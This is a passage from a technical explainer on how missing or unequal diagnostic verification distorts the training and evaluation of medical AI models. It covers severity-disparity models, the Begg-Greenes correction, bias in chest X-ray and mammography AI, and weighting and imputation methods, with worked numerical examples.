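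severity at time t = severity at first visit + rate of progression × t

Severity then influences four measurements: the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, a blood marker of heart strain called BNP, blood pressure and heart rate. It also influences how often the patient visits:

log(visit rate) = baseline + effect of severity + effect of group

The model allows for three disparities. Some groups may have more severe disease at their first visit, some may get worse faster even while receiving care, and some may visit less often than equally ill people in other groups.

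Chiang and colleagues proved that a model that ignores any one of these disparities underestimates severity in the disadvantaged group and overestimates it in the advantaged group. For example, suppose average severity at the first visit is 0 in group A and 2 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Doctors see a symptom score equal to severity plus random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. If a patient scores 1, the best estimate of her severity is halfway between her score and her group's average, which is 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B. A model that ignores group and is trained on equal numbers of patients from each will estimate 1 in both cases.

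Differences in visit frequency have a similar effect. If people in one group see a doctor only when they are very ill, a visit from one of them suggests more severe disease than a visit from someone who comes often, and the absence of a visit is weaker evidence of good health. The proof covers one disparity at a time. It extends to several only if they all favor the same group, because otherwise the errors can cancel.

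In simulations, ignoring differences in severity at the first visit caused the largest error. It made estimates for the underserved group too low by 0.89 on average, where 1 is the standard deviation of severity at the first visit in the reference group. Ignoring differences in visit frequency made them too low by 0.37, and ignoring differences in the rate of progression by 0.04. The full model's average error was 0.02. The simulated patients followed the model's assumptions, so these results confirm the mathematics but don't show that the assumptions hold for real patients.

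In the hospital data, Black patients' severity at their first visit was 0.22 higher than White patients', and Asian patients' was 0.27 higher. The average patient's severity rose by 0.62 over 8.5 years, the longest follow-up in the data. At that rate, Black patients had their first visit 3.0 years further into the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years further. Black patients also visited 10% less often than White patients with equally severe disease. When the model left out group differences, it ranked fewer of Black and Hispanic patients' visits among the most severe quarter.

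Nobody knows these patients' true severity, so Chiang and colleagues checked how well the model predicted later measurements. Its predictions were better than those from a line fitted to each patient's past measurements, but somewhat worse than assuming the latest measurement would stay the same. The study included only patients with records at least six months apart, which excludes people who came once and never returned. If those people were mostly from underserved groups, the study may understate the disparities. The records also omit visits to other hospitals, so some of the 10% gap may reflect care elsewhere.

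### Late testing or faster disease

Many combinations of hidden disease and unequal testing could produce the same records. Statisticians call a model identifiable if each set of parameter values predicts a different pattern of data. If a model isn't identifiable, even unlimited data isn't enough to tell which combination is right.

A developer who knows only the stage distribution can't tell whether doctors test the undertested group half as often or its disease progresses twice as fast. If patients in this group have a 5% chance of a test and a 10% chance of progressing in each period, the formula for the share of cases found early gives 34%. It also gives 34% if those chances are 10% and 21%. More testing would remove the disparity in the first case but only part of it in the second.

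The dates of tests help a little. A negative test followed a year later by a diagnosis of late disease suggests fast progression, provided the negative result was correct. But most people in the undertested group have no negative test, and their follow-up ends at diagnosis, so nobody observes how quickly they get worse. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore assumed that, in every group, the disease progresses at the same rate and late disease leads to testing equally often. Under these assumptions, the model attributes later stages at diagnosis to less testing. They support identifiability with simulations, in which the model recovered most of the true rates closely, but they give no proof.

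In another simulation, the assumption about progression was wrong. The undertested group's true chance of progressing was 13% per period, compared with 10% in the reference group. The model attributed some of this faster progression to less testing, so it estimated the undertested group's chance of a test during early disease as 4.3% instead of the true 5%. The corrected predictions were then too high, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.90, but this was still closer to 1 than the 1.28 without the correction.

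Chiang and colleagues could prove their model identifiable because they observed patients repeatedly after the first visit. They set the scale so that White patients' severity at the first visit has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. White patients' data then determine how severity relates to the four measurements. Given that relationship, one can infer how severe other groups' disease was on arrival from their first measurements, how fast it progresses from later measurements, and how often they seek care from the timing of their visits.

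The proof assumes that patients with equally severe disease have the same measurements, on average, in every group. If BNP ran lower in one group at equal severity, the model would underestimate how sick that group's patients are. The researchers note that letting the relationship between severity and measurements vary by group would make the model unidentifiable.

This model has no data from before the first visit, so its estimate that Black patients arrived 3.0 years later assumes that everyone's disease progresses at the average rate. If Black patients' disease had progressed twice as fast before they reached the hospital, the same difference in severity would correspond to a delay of 1.5 years.

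## How incomplete verification distorts measured accuracy

Test labels usually come from the same records as training labels, so both lack the same diagnoses. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, equal accuracy across groups on such a test set doesn't prove that a model is fair. Unequal accuracy doesn't prove that it is unfair either, because random errors in one group's labels can lower the model's measured accuracy for that group without changing its true accuracy.

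A model can appear accurate by detecting what doctors have already done. When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders blood cultures and a lactate test and starts antibiotics. If the model uses those orders as inputs, its risk score rises. The sepsis label requires some of the same orders, so the rise counts as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

This may explain why the sepsis model mentioned earlier did much worse in a 2024 evaluation that scored only the predictions it made before treatment. Suppose 100 patients have a sepsis label. The model flags 25 before treatment and 60 only after the doctor has started antibiotics, and it misses the other 15. Its sensitivity over the whole stay is 85%, but only 25 of its warnings came early enough to be useful.

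Scoring only early predictions removes the credit for late alarms but doesn't change the labels. If the model warns about a patient whose sepsis nobody recognizes, the warning still counts as a false alarm. A warning also counts as false if a doctor treats the infection early enough to prevent organ failure, because that patient never meets the definition of sepsis.

### Partial and differential verification

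To check a model's result for a patient, researchers need a reference standard, such as a biopsy. Under partial verification, some patients get no reference standard. Under differential verification, patients get different ones, such as a biopsy for some and only follow-up for others. Some authors call partial verification ascertainment bias, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, although that term usually covers much more.

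Partial verification is common when the reference standard requires surgery. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a 2026 review of tests for thyroid nodules, found it to be the most frequent source of bias, because pathologists could usually confirm only the nodules that surgeons removed. AI models trained and tested on those patients probably appear more accurate than they would among all the patients doctors need to assess. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes an appendicitis model trained on 551 children who all had surgery, so it had no examples of children whom doctors decided not to operate on.

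Selection by surgery can also make a model look worse. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* tested language models only on patients with surgically confirmed diagnoses. Surgeons often don't remove a lump that looks clearly benign on a scan, so the benign cases in the study were probably unusually difficult to diagnose. This may partly explain the models' low accuracy on them.

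Researchers often have an ethical reason to use differential verification. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study of a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease in children. The researchers reserved endoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, for children who were likely to have the disease, and followed the others for a year. Follow-up might miss mild disease, but it might also reveal disease that an endoscopy at the start would have missed, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

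The choice of reference standard can also depend on the result of the test under evaluation. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels that served as the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no evidence of a clot.

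### What partial verification does to 10,000 patients

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 1,000 are ill, and a model detects the illness with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors verify whether the illness is present in 90% of the people the model flags and 10% of the others.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Flagged and verified | 720 | 810 | 1,530 |
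| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Not flagged but verified | 20 | 810 | 830 |

An analyst who uses only verified patients sees 740 ill people, of whom the model flagged 720, for a sensitivity of 97.3%. She also sees 1,620 healthy people, of whom the model flagged half, for a specificity of 50%. The model appears to catch nearly everyone who is ill but also to raise many false alarms.

The analyst could instead count unverified people as healthy, as many developers do. The sensitivity is still 720 out of 740, or 97.3%, which is 17 points too high, and the analyst sees only 20 of the 200 patients the model missed. The model did not flag 8,280 of the 9,260 apparently healthy people, so the specificity is now 89.4%, which looks like a large improvement. The positive predictive value is too low, at 720 out of 1,700, or 42.4%, instead of 47.1%, because 80 flagged people who are ill never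 had the reference standard.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

In this example, verified people are ill at the same rate as all people with the same model result. That rate is 47.1% among people the model flagged and 2.4% among those it did not flag. Begg and Greenes used this fact in 1983 to recover a test's true sensitivity and specificity.

Let *T* be 1 if the model flags a person, *D* be 1 if the person is ill, and *V* be 1 if the person receives the reference standard. By Bayes' theorem, sensitivity is

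P(T = 1 | D = 1) = P(D = 1 | T = 1) P(T = 1) / [P(D = 1 | T = 1) P(T = 1) + P(D = 1 | T = 0) P(T = 0)]

The analyst knows how many people the model flagged, which gives her P(T). She doesn't know P(D | T), the share of ill people among those flagged or not flagged, because many of them never had the reference standard. The correction assumes that, among people with the same model result, ill and healthy people are equally likely to be verified:

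P(V = 1 | T, D) = P(V = 1 | T)

If so, verified people represent everyone with the same result:

P(D | T, V = 1) = P(V = 1 | T, D) P(D | T) / P(V = 1 | T) = P(D | T)

The analyst can now estimate that 800 of the 1,700 flagged people are ill (1,700 × 720/1,530), as are 200 of the 8,300 others (8,300 × 20/830). Sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The remaining 900 flagged people and 8,100 others must be healthy, so specificity is 8,100 out of 9,000, or 90%.

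The same method works for computer programs that search health records for people with a disease. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program labels 100 patients as cases and 1,000 as healthy. Researchers read 50 charts from each group and find that 49 of the patients labeled as cases and 3 of those labeled healthy have the disease. The uncorrected sensitivity is 49 out of 52, or 94.2%. Scaled to the full groups, these samples imply 98 detected cases and 60 missed ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 62.0%.

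The article's confidence interval for sensitivity, 55% to 68%, looks too narrow. Its interval for the negative predictive value, 83.8% to 97.9%, would mean between 21 and 162 missed cases, and so a sensitivity between about 38% and 82%.

Researchers can ensure that the correction's assumption holds by choosing charts at random, but doctors consider much more than a model's result when they choose whom to test. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, about a test for breast cancer, describes a version of the correction that also uses imaging and clinical information. The analyst does the calculation separately for each kind of patient and adds up the results. This version applies the "missing at random" condition to evaluation. It allows verification to depend on the model's result and recorded characteristics, but not on anything else related to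 the disease.

### When the assumption fails

In the example of 10,000 people, doctors might be more likely to test an unflagged person who looks unwell, without recording why. They still verify 830 of the unflagged people, but 60 of those are ill instead of 20. The correction now gives an estimate of 600 missed cases and a sensitivity of 57%. If instead the ill people in this group are poorer and have more trouble getting a test, doctors might find only 5 cases among the 830. The correction then gives 50 missed cases and a sensitivity of 94%. The true sensitivity is 80% in both situations, and the analyst can't tell from her data which one she is in. Without any assumption about the unverified people, the original counts are compatible with any sensitivity from 9% to 98%.

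Even when the assumption behind a correction holds, the corrected sensitivity may depend on a few patients. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 40 of 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy. If 5 of those biopsies find cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. If 2 do, it is 77%, and if none do, it is 100%.

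Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, of whom about a tenth were ill and a tenth were verified. The test's true AUC was 0.750. The corrected estimates were right on average, but 95% of them fell between 0.577 and 0.860. A fully verified study of 100 people would be about as precise.

The same weakness appears in published research. One study of a self-administered test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. But in a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases, a few more or fewer made little difference.

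Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, note that statisticians recommend giving the reference standard to a random share of people with negative results. Their own data, from a British prostate cancer study, show why. All 403 men had a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged something on his MRI scan. The simple correction for verification bias applies his result to the other 220, so it estimates that either all of them had cancer or none did, depending on his one biopsy.

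### When doctors verify one group less

Fairness audits compare a model's accuracy between groups, so they give wrong results when verification rates differ. The table below adds two undertested groups to the earlier example. Each of the three groups has 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ill, and the model's specificity is 90% in each. The measured figures count unverified people as healthy.

| | Share verified (flagged / not flagged) | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True positive predictive value | Measured positive predictive value |
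|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested group | 90% / 10% | 80% | 97.3% | 47.1% | 42.4% |
| Undertested group, equally good model | 50% / 2% | 80% | 99.0% | 47.1% | 23.5% |
| Undertested group, worse model | 50% / 2% | 60% | 97.4% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

In the middle row, the model works equally well for the undertested and well-tested groups. But an auditor would see that fewer than a quarter of its warnings in the undertested group lead to a diagnosis, compared with 42% in the well-tested group. As with the observed-to-expected ratios earlier, the model would seem to exaggerate risk in the undertested group, and the auditor might raise that group's cutoff to compensate.

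In the bottom row's group, the model misses 400 ill people, twice as many as in the well-tested group, but its measured sensitivity is the same to within a tenth of a point. Since its positive predictive value also looks low, the auditor might again raise the cutoff when she should lower it. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that a model may look inaccurate in a group whose disease doctors have underdiagnosed, or look accurate because it repeats the doctors' omissions.

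Applying the Begg-Greenes correction to each group separately would recover the true figures, but the correction is least reliable for the group that needs it most. In the middle row, doctors verify 166 unflagged people and find 4 cases. If by chance they had found 2 cases, the corrected sensitivity would have been 89%, and if they had found 6, it would have been 73%.

Giving everyone the same reference standard avoids these problems among the people in a study. In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026), the same expert team diagnosed all 639 toddlers from recorded assessments and questionnaires. Several standard measures of fairness still gave conflicting results. False positives were more common in advantaged groups, and the researchers think this may mean that the algorithm underdiagnoses autism in minority children.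 But 80% of the toddlers were autistic, and all were already enrolled in a public program for children with developmental delays, so the study can't show how well the algorithm would work for children whose parents never found the program.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

The best-known claim that medical AI underdiagnoses disadvantaged patients comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained models on three public collections totaling more than 700,000 chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda. The models predicted diseases and a "no finding" label, which means that an image shows none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as the share of its patients with a recorded disease whom the model labeled "no finding".

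In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The Stanford data showed the same pattern for sex and age, but only the Boston data included race and insurance. In the Bethesda data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but that hospital admits patients for research studies, and the estimate for those over 80 was based on very few images.

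Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. They argued that simple noise should increase both kinds of error, and concluded that the models were selectively labeling patients in these groups healthy.

However, differences between groups in how common or obvious disease is can produce the same pattern if one cutoff applies to everyone. For example, a model might correctly assign each patient a risk of 20%, 50% or 80% and label those at 20% "no finding".

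| | Patients at 20% / 50% / 80% risk | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older group | 200 / 400 / 400 | 40 of 560 (7%) | 280 of 440 (64%) |
| Younger group | 600 / 300 / 100 | 120 of 350 (34%) | 170 of 650 (26%) |

The model misses far more disease in the younger group and raises far fewer false alarms there, although it has not underestimated anyone's risk. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single cutoff, and disease was less common in some groups, especially patients under 20. They also reported a measure that favored women and younger people, who were less likely than men and older people to be ill when the models labeled them healthy.

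They answered that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable, because an ill patient is no better off for belonging to a group in which the disease is rare. That is a reasonable view of what a hospital should aim for, but it doesn't show that biased training data caused the gap, and retraining on better labels might not close it.

Errors in the test labels could also create or hide a gap in underdiagnosis rates between groups. Software produced the labels from radiologists' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. For example, if 300 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill and a model misses 60 of them, its true underdiagnosis rate is 20%. Suppose the model also correctly clears 630 of the 700 healthy patients. If the software wrongly marks one in ten healthy patients as ill, 63 of those correct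 "no finding" results count as missed disease, and the measured underdiagnosis rate rises to 33%.

Missing diagnoses make the model's measured underdiagnosis rate too low if the radiologists tended to overlook the same patients as the model. Suppose a model missed the disease in 60 of 300 patients, a rate of 20%. If the radiologists' reports omit the disease in 45 of those 60 patients and in 30 of the 240 whom the model caught, the measured rate is 15 out of 225, or 7%. If radiologists underdiagnosed Black patients in this way, the true gap could be larger than the study found.

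*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* also raises an objection about confounding, taken from a 2022 commentary by Mukherjee and colleagues. If a model does badly in older people and the women in a dataset are older than the men, it will seem to do badly in women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out their results for Medicare patients because of age, and their breakdown by pairs of characteristics helps a little, but they didn't compare patients who were similar in every recorded respect.

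### Newer chest X-ray models and expert labels

Some of these objections carry less weight against a later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It mainly tested CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. Such a model still learns from what radiologists chose to write, though it might seem less likely to absorb labeling errors.

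Yang and colleagues compared the model with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford, using labels that other radiologists had made by examining the images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists overall, with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But the differences between groups in how often it missed disease were significantly larger than the radiologists', for example between Black women and white men. Labeling software can't explain these larger gaps, because experts made the labels. Differences in how common disease is can't fully explain them either, because the model and the radiologists assessed the same patients. The model did use one cutoff for everyone, though, while radiologists can weigh each image as they see fit.

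The study's p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, make the size of the gaps look more certain than it is. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection come from Black patients. If the test set is similar, it includes fewer than 40 Black patients, and only some of them would show any given finding. The p-values probably come from resampling the same images many times, which doesn't add any patients.

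Yang and colleagues also tested the model on 39,053 Spanish images labeled by physicians. Sensitivity differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings. It differed by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 of the 48. Some of these differences are hard to interpret. The largest age gap, 100 points, was for breathing tubes in the neck, which are not a disease, and only 163 images showed one.

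On the Boston images, CheXzero, which learned without disease labels, had smaller gaps between groups than a conventional model with nearly the same AUC. On the other four collections, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps. CheXzero's internal representation also contained information about patients' race, which radiologists could barely guess from the images. The earlier experiments with deliberately erased diagnoses showed that a model that can tell groups apart can also learn each group's rate of missed diagnosis, but that doesn't prove CheXzero did so.

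Experts can label only what is visible in an image, so a patient whose disease doesn't show up on an X-ray is still labeled healthy. In the 2021 study, the Boston comparisons by race and insurance cover only patients admitted to intensive care, who were already very ill and receiving a great deal of attention, because the records lacked those details for everyone else. Neither study can measure disease in people who never had a chest X-ray, and most of the harm from unequal access may fall on them.

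### Mammography and cancers that appear later

In breast cancer screening, doctors give further tests only to women they recall after a suspicious mammogram. Researchers rely on follow-up to identify cancers in everyone else, so this is differential verification. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* uses typical definitions from Norway. A cancer is screen-detected if doctors diagnose it after a recall and within six months of the mammogram. It is an interval cancer if they diagnose it within 24 months of a negative screening, or 6 to 24 months after a false alarm.

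When researchers run an AI system on old mammograms, the human readers' decisions have already determined which women had a biopsy. If the system flags a tumor that both readers overlooked, nobody examines the woman further. The flag counts as correct only if the cancer is diagnosed before follow-up ends.

In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial system on 257,671 Danish mammograms with up to 24 months of follow-up. They set its cutoff so it would find as many of the 2,041 cancers as the first human reader did.

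| | First reader | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (1,479) | 1,262 | 1,162 |
| Interval cancers (562) | 39 | 139 |
| All cancers | 1,301 | 1,301 |

The comparison favors the human readers, because a cancer could be screen-detected only if they had recalled the woman. It also makes the AI system's false alarms look worse than they may be. At this cutoff the system would have recalled 3,369 more women than the first reader did, and some of them may have had cancers that nobody found within 24 months. To address this problem, Elhakim and colleagues ran an extra analysis that included cancers diagnosed up to seven years after screening.

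Counting only screen-detected cancers also gives a misleading picture of progress. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a 2026 study from Norway, found that a newer version of one system gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the older version. The share for interval cancers hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, so the improvement was in spotting cancers that radiologists were already finding.

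Longer follow-up corrects some of these errors. In the British study of Google's system, Kelly and colleagues credited it with detecting about 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed only at the next screening. With two years of follow-up, those flags would all have counted as false alarms. The system had marked the breast that later proved to have cancer in 86% of these cases and the exact place in 53%, so many of the flags were probably not due to chance. But a cancer diagnosed after three years may not have existed at the time of the first mammogram, so no length of follow-up is entirely right. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, another Norwegian study, counted a woman with a high AI score as free of cancer only after two further negative screenings.

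Many studies do less. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million mammograms and named verification bias as the main limitation. By their count, only seven studies linked women with negative screenings to a cancer registry, and the other six reported only screen-detected cancers. (Elsewhere the review credits eleven studies with including interval cancers, so the exact number is unclear.)

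In a retrospective simulation, replacing a human reader with AI can hardly ever increase the number of screen-detected cancers, because doctors found those cancers by examining women whom the human readers had recalled. Among the Danish women, the replacement reduced the number from 1,479 to 1,425. A live trial can show an increase, because doctors also examine the women whom the AI helps to flag. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading, with about 40,000 in each group. Its early results, as reported in Sossavi and colleagues' review, were 244 screen-detected cancers with AI and 203 without.

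Finding more cancers at screening could also mean more overdiagnosis, so the trial's interval cancers are a useful check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Among the 105,934 women, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, but sensitivity rose significantly and specificity was 98.5%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial is much stronger evidence than the simulations because randomization makes the two groups similar in both access to care and risk.

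Incomplete verification can distort comparisons of screening accuracy between ethnic or income groups. A cancer that screening misses enters the data as an interval cancer only if the woman notices a symptom, sees a doctor and gets a biopsy. Suppose screening finds 60 of 100 cancers in each of two groups. Within two years, doctors diagnose 30 of the 40 missed cancers in one group and 15 in the other. Measured sensitivity is then 67% in the group with better access and 80% in the group with worse access, although the true figure is 60% in both.

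Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between the AI system and the first human reader across levels of deprivation or ethnic groups. Since both were judged against the same women's outcomes, unequal follow-up probably affected them similarly. But the smaller groups included few cancers. Among the 2,192 women in the most deprived tenth, the system's sensitivity was 7 percentage points higher than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

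## Whether epidemiological corrections carry over to model training

Epidemiologists have worked with missing diagnoses for decades, usually to estimate one number, such as how common a disease is or, with the Begg-Greenes correction, how often a test detects it. But training a model requires a label for each patient, and a correction can get a population's disease rate right without showing which patients are ill.

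### Weighting the patients whom doctors tested

Inverse-probability weighting excludes the untested patients and uses similar tested patients to represent them, much as the censoring weights did for patients who left a database. An analyst estimates the probability *e*(*x*) that a patient with recorded characteristics *x* is tested, then gives each tested patient a weight of 1/*e*(*x*). A tested patient who had an 80% chance of a test gets a weight of 1.25, while one who had a 2% chance gets a weight of 50, representing herself and 49 similar untested patients.

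To train a model this way, a developer minimizes

sum over tested patients of: loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) / *e*(*x*)

where the loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction *f*(*x*) when the test result was *y*. This works if results are missing at random. It also needs overlap. For this purpose only half of the overlap condition matters, namely that every kind of patient has some real chance of a test. Patients whom doctors always test already have labels.

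Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them at high risk according to their records. Doctors test 800 of the high-risk patients and find 240 cases. They test only 180 of the other 9,000, or 2%, and find 9 cases. About 25% of tested patients are ill. Weighting each case by the inverse of its group's testing rate gives 240 × 1.25 + 9 × 50 = 750 cases, or 7.5% of all patients, which is correct if the assumptions hold.

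Testing probabilities can easily be this low. *Methodological innovations in studying marginalized populations in research on neurodegeneration and ageing* explains that analysts can combine weights when people are missing for several reasons, such as never enrolling or dropping out. If 50% of a group joins a study, 40% of those who join stay in it, and 10% of those who stay get a test, the combined probability of being tested is 2%.

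But nine cases now represent 450. The doctors could easily have found six or twelve by chance, and the estimate would then have been 6% or 9%. Under the usual formula for unequal weights, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 980 tested patients carry about as much information as 222 equally weighted ones. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain the general reason in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. The probability is in the denominator of the variance, so the variance has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero.

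Large weights cause more trouble in model training than in epidemiology. If three of the nine low-risk patients with the disease happen to take the same allergy pill, the program learns from the equivalent of 150 ill people on that pill. Epidemiologists often cap the largest weights. *LEEP excision depth is not independently associated with margin positivity*, a 2026 study of cervical surgery, cut off its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles and found nearly identical weighted and unweighted results, but it was estimating a single association between the depth of surgery and a later result. *Dealing with missing data in laboratory test results*, which used Japanese hospital data, found weights of 20 or more in some hospitals and recommends checking whether capping them changes the results.

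Capping the weights weakens the correction when low-risk patients are the ones who need it. With a cap of 10 in the example, the 180 tested low-risk patients represent 1,800 people instead of 9,000. The estimated disease rate rises to 13.9%, and the model again learns mostly from people whom doctors already suspected of having the disease.

Weighting may also change less than developers expect. If the model's inputs include everything that explains testing, then tested patients with a given record are ill as often as all patients with that record. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* points out that training only on tested patients can then reach the right answer with enough data. In that case, the weights only change how much each patient counts in training.

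Epidemiological corrections matter more when the model leaves out something that affects both testing and disease. Imagine 100 insured and 100 uninsured patients who are otherwise alike. Doctors test 80 of the insured, 10% of whom are ill, and 20 of the uninsured, 30% of whom are ill. They find 14 cases in 100 tests, while the true rate is 20%. A model without insurance status as an input would learn 14%. Weights calculated from insurance status would correct this to 20%, and the finished model still wouldn't need insurance status as an input.

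### The doubly robust version

A doubly robust estimate combines weighting with a second model, *m*(*x*), which predicts the chance of disease. For each patient the analyst calculates

*m*(*x*) + *T* × (*Y* − *m*(*x*)) / *e*(*x*)

where *T* is 1 for tested patients and 0 for others, and *Y* is the test result. The estimate for the population is the average of these values. It is correct in the long run if either model is correct, which explains the name.

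In the hospital example, suppose *m* correctly predicts a 30% rate of illness for high-risk patients but predicts 3% for the others, whose true rate is 5%. The predictions add up to 570 cases. Among the 180 low-risk patients who were tested, *m* predicts 5.4 cases, but doctors found 9. Multiplying the difference of 3.6 by the weight of 50 adds 180 cases, which gives the correct total of 750. If *m* had been right and the weights wrong, the differences would have averaged zero, and the total would still have been 750.

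An untested low-risk patient gets a value of 0.03. A tested one gets 0.03 − 0.03 × 50, or about −1.5, if healthy, and 0.03 + 0.97 × 50, or about 48.5, if ill. These values average out correctly, but those for tested patients are not probabilities.

Some methods train a model on such values. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* compared one of these methods with simpler approaches on 20,000 simulated patients, a quarter of whom received a test. The simulated doctors applied a sharp rule, so many patients had almost no chance of a test. The researchers repeated the comparison with 12 different rules for who was ill.

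| Training method | Median AUC | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.829 | 0.598 to 0.874 |
| Tested patients only | 0.808 | 0.623 to 0.876 |
| Filling in missing results once | 0.676 | 0.644 to 0.715 |
| Doubly robust | 0.643 | 0.558 to 0.769 |

For comparison, counting untested patients as healthy gave a median of 0.657. Weighting did best in the typical case but could also do very badly, and a developer without the true outcomes can't tell which case applies. The doubly robust method did no better than ignoring the problem. That result may be partly specific to this setup, because the researchers trimmed the testing probabilities at 5% to keep the method's estimates between 0 and 1, which they suspect introduced bias.

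The method suits evaluation much better than training, since an evaluator does want an average. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, replaced the disease in the formula with a model's error to predict how well a finished model will work at a new hospital. They used intensive care records from several US hospitals. Their first experiment kept the real patients but simulated their outcomes and which outcomes were observed, so that they knew the right answer. Their estimator was the least biased in the three hospitals whose patients differed from the training hospital's. Simply multiplying the weights together gave a significant bias.

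The researchers then used real laboratory tests, such as troponin, whose results exist only when a doctor ordered them. On this data, plain weighting produced relatively wide margins of error, and nobody could check any of the estimates because the true error was unknown. In a further simulation, an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and disease. Every estimator, including their own, became more biased as that factor's influence grew.

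### Filling in the missing results

Multiple imputation keeps the untested patients and invents plausible results for them. The analyst fits a model to the tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's chance of disease. She then draws a result at random with that chance, and repeats this to make, say, 20 complete copies of the data. She analyzes each copy separately and averages the answers. If *W* is the average variance within a copy, *B* the variance between copies and *M* the number of copies, the total variance is

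*W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

so the final margin of error includes the uncertainty about the missing results.

This method also assumes that results are missing at random. In the earlier example of 200 patients with identical records, doctors found 34 cases among the 100 they tested. Imputation would therefore add about 34 cases among the 100 untested patients, although only 16 are ill.

*Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) compares the two methods. Weighting requires only a model of whether a person's data are complete, while imputation requires a model of all the missing values together. The imputation model is harder to build, but imputation generally gives more precise estimates. With either method, an inadequate model can cause serious bias if a lot of data is missing.

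Even a good imputation model adds little to model training. If a patient's estimated risk is 5%, she is ill in about one of the 20 copies. This doesn't matter to epidemiologists, who never look at one person's result. A prediction model trained on all 20 copies learns that patients like her have a 5% risk, which the imputation model had already estimated. The imputed labels contain no information beyond the tested patients' results. *The coverage gap in PREVENT*, a 2026 article about a US heart-risk calculator, similarly argues that imputing missing inputs works for a cohort but doesn't replace one patient's missing blood result when a doctor needs it.

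Imputation could help if the analyst has information that the finished model won't have. For example, a blood result from the following year is strong evidence of whether an untested patient was ill, though no model could use it at the time of the visit.

Correction can also do harm. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, removed outcomes from simulated data, a Mexican COVID-19 dataset and a US diabetes survey, then compared several corrections. Imputation with random forests did worst on all three, and worse than training only on patients whose outcomes were kept, with no correction. This is expected in the simulated data, where removal depended on the outcome itself, which breaks the method's assumption. But in the two real datasets, removal depended only on recorded characteristics, so the assumption held, yet imputation still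 came last.

### Comparisons on hospital records

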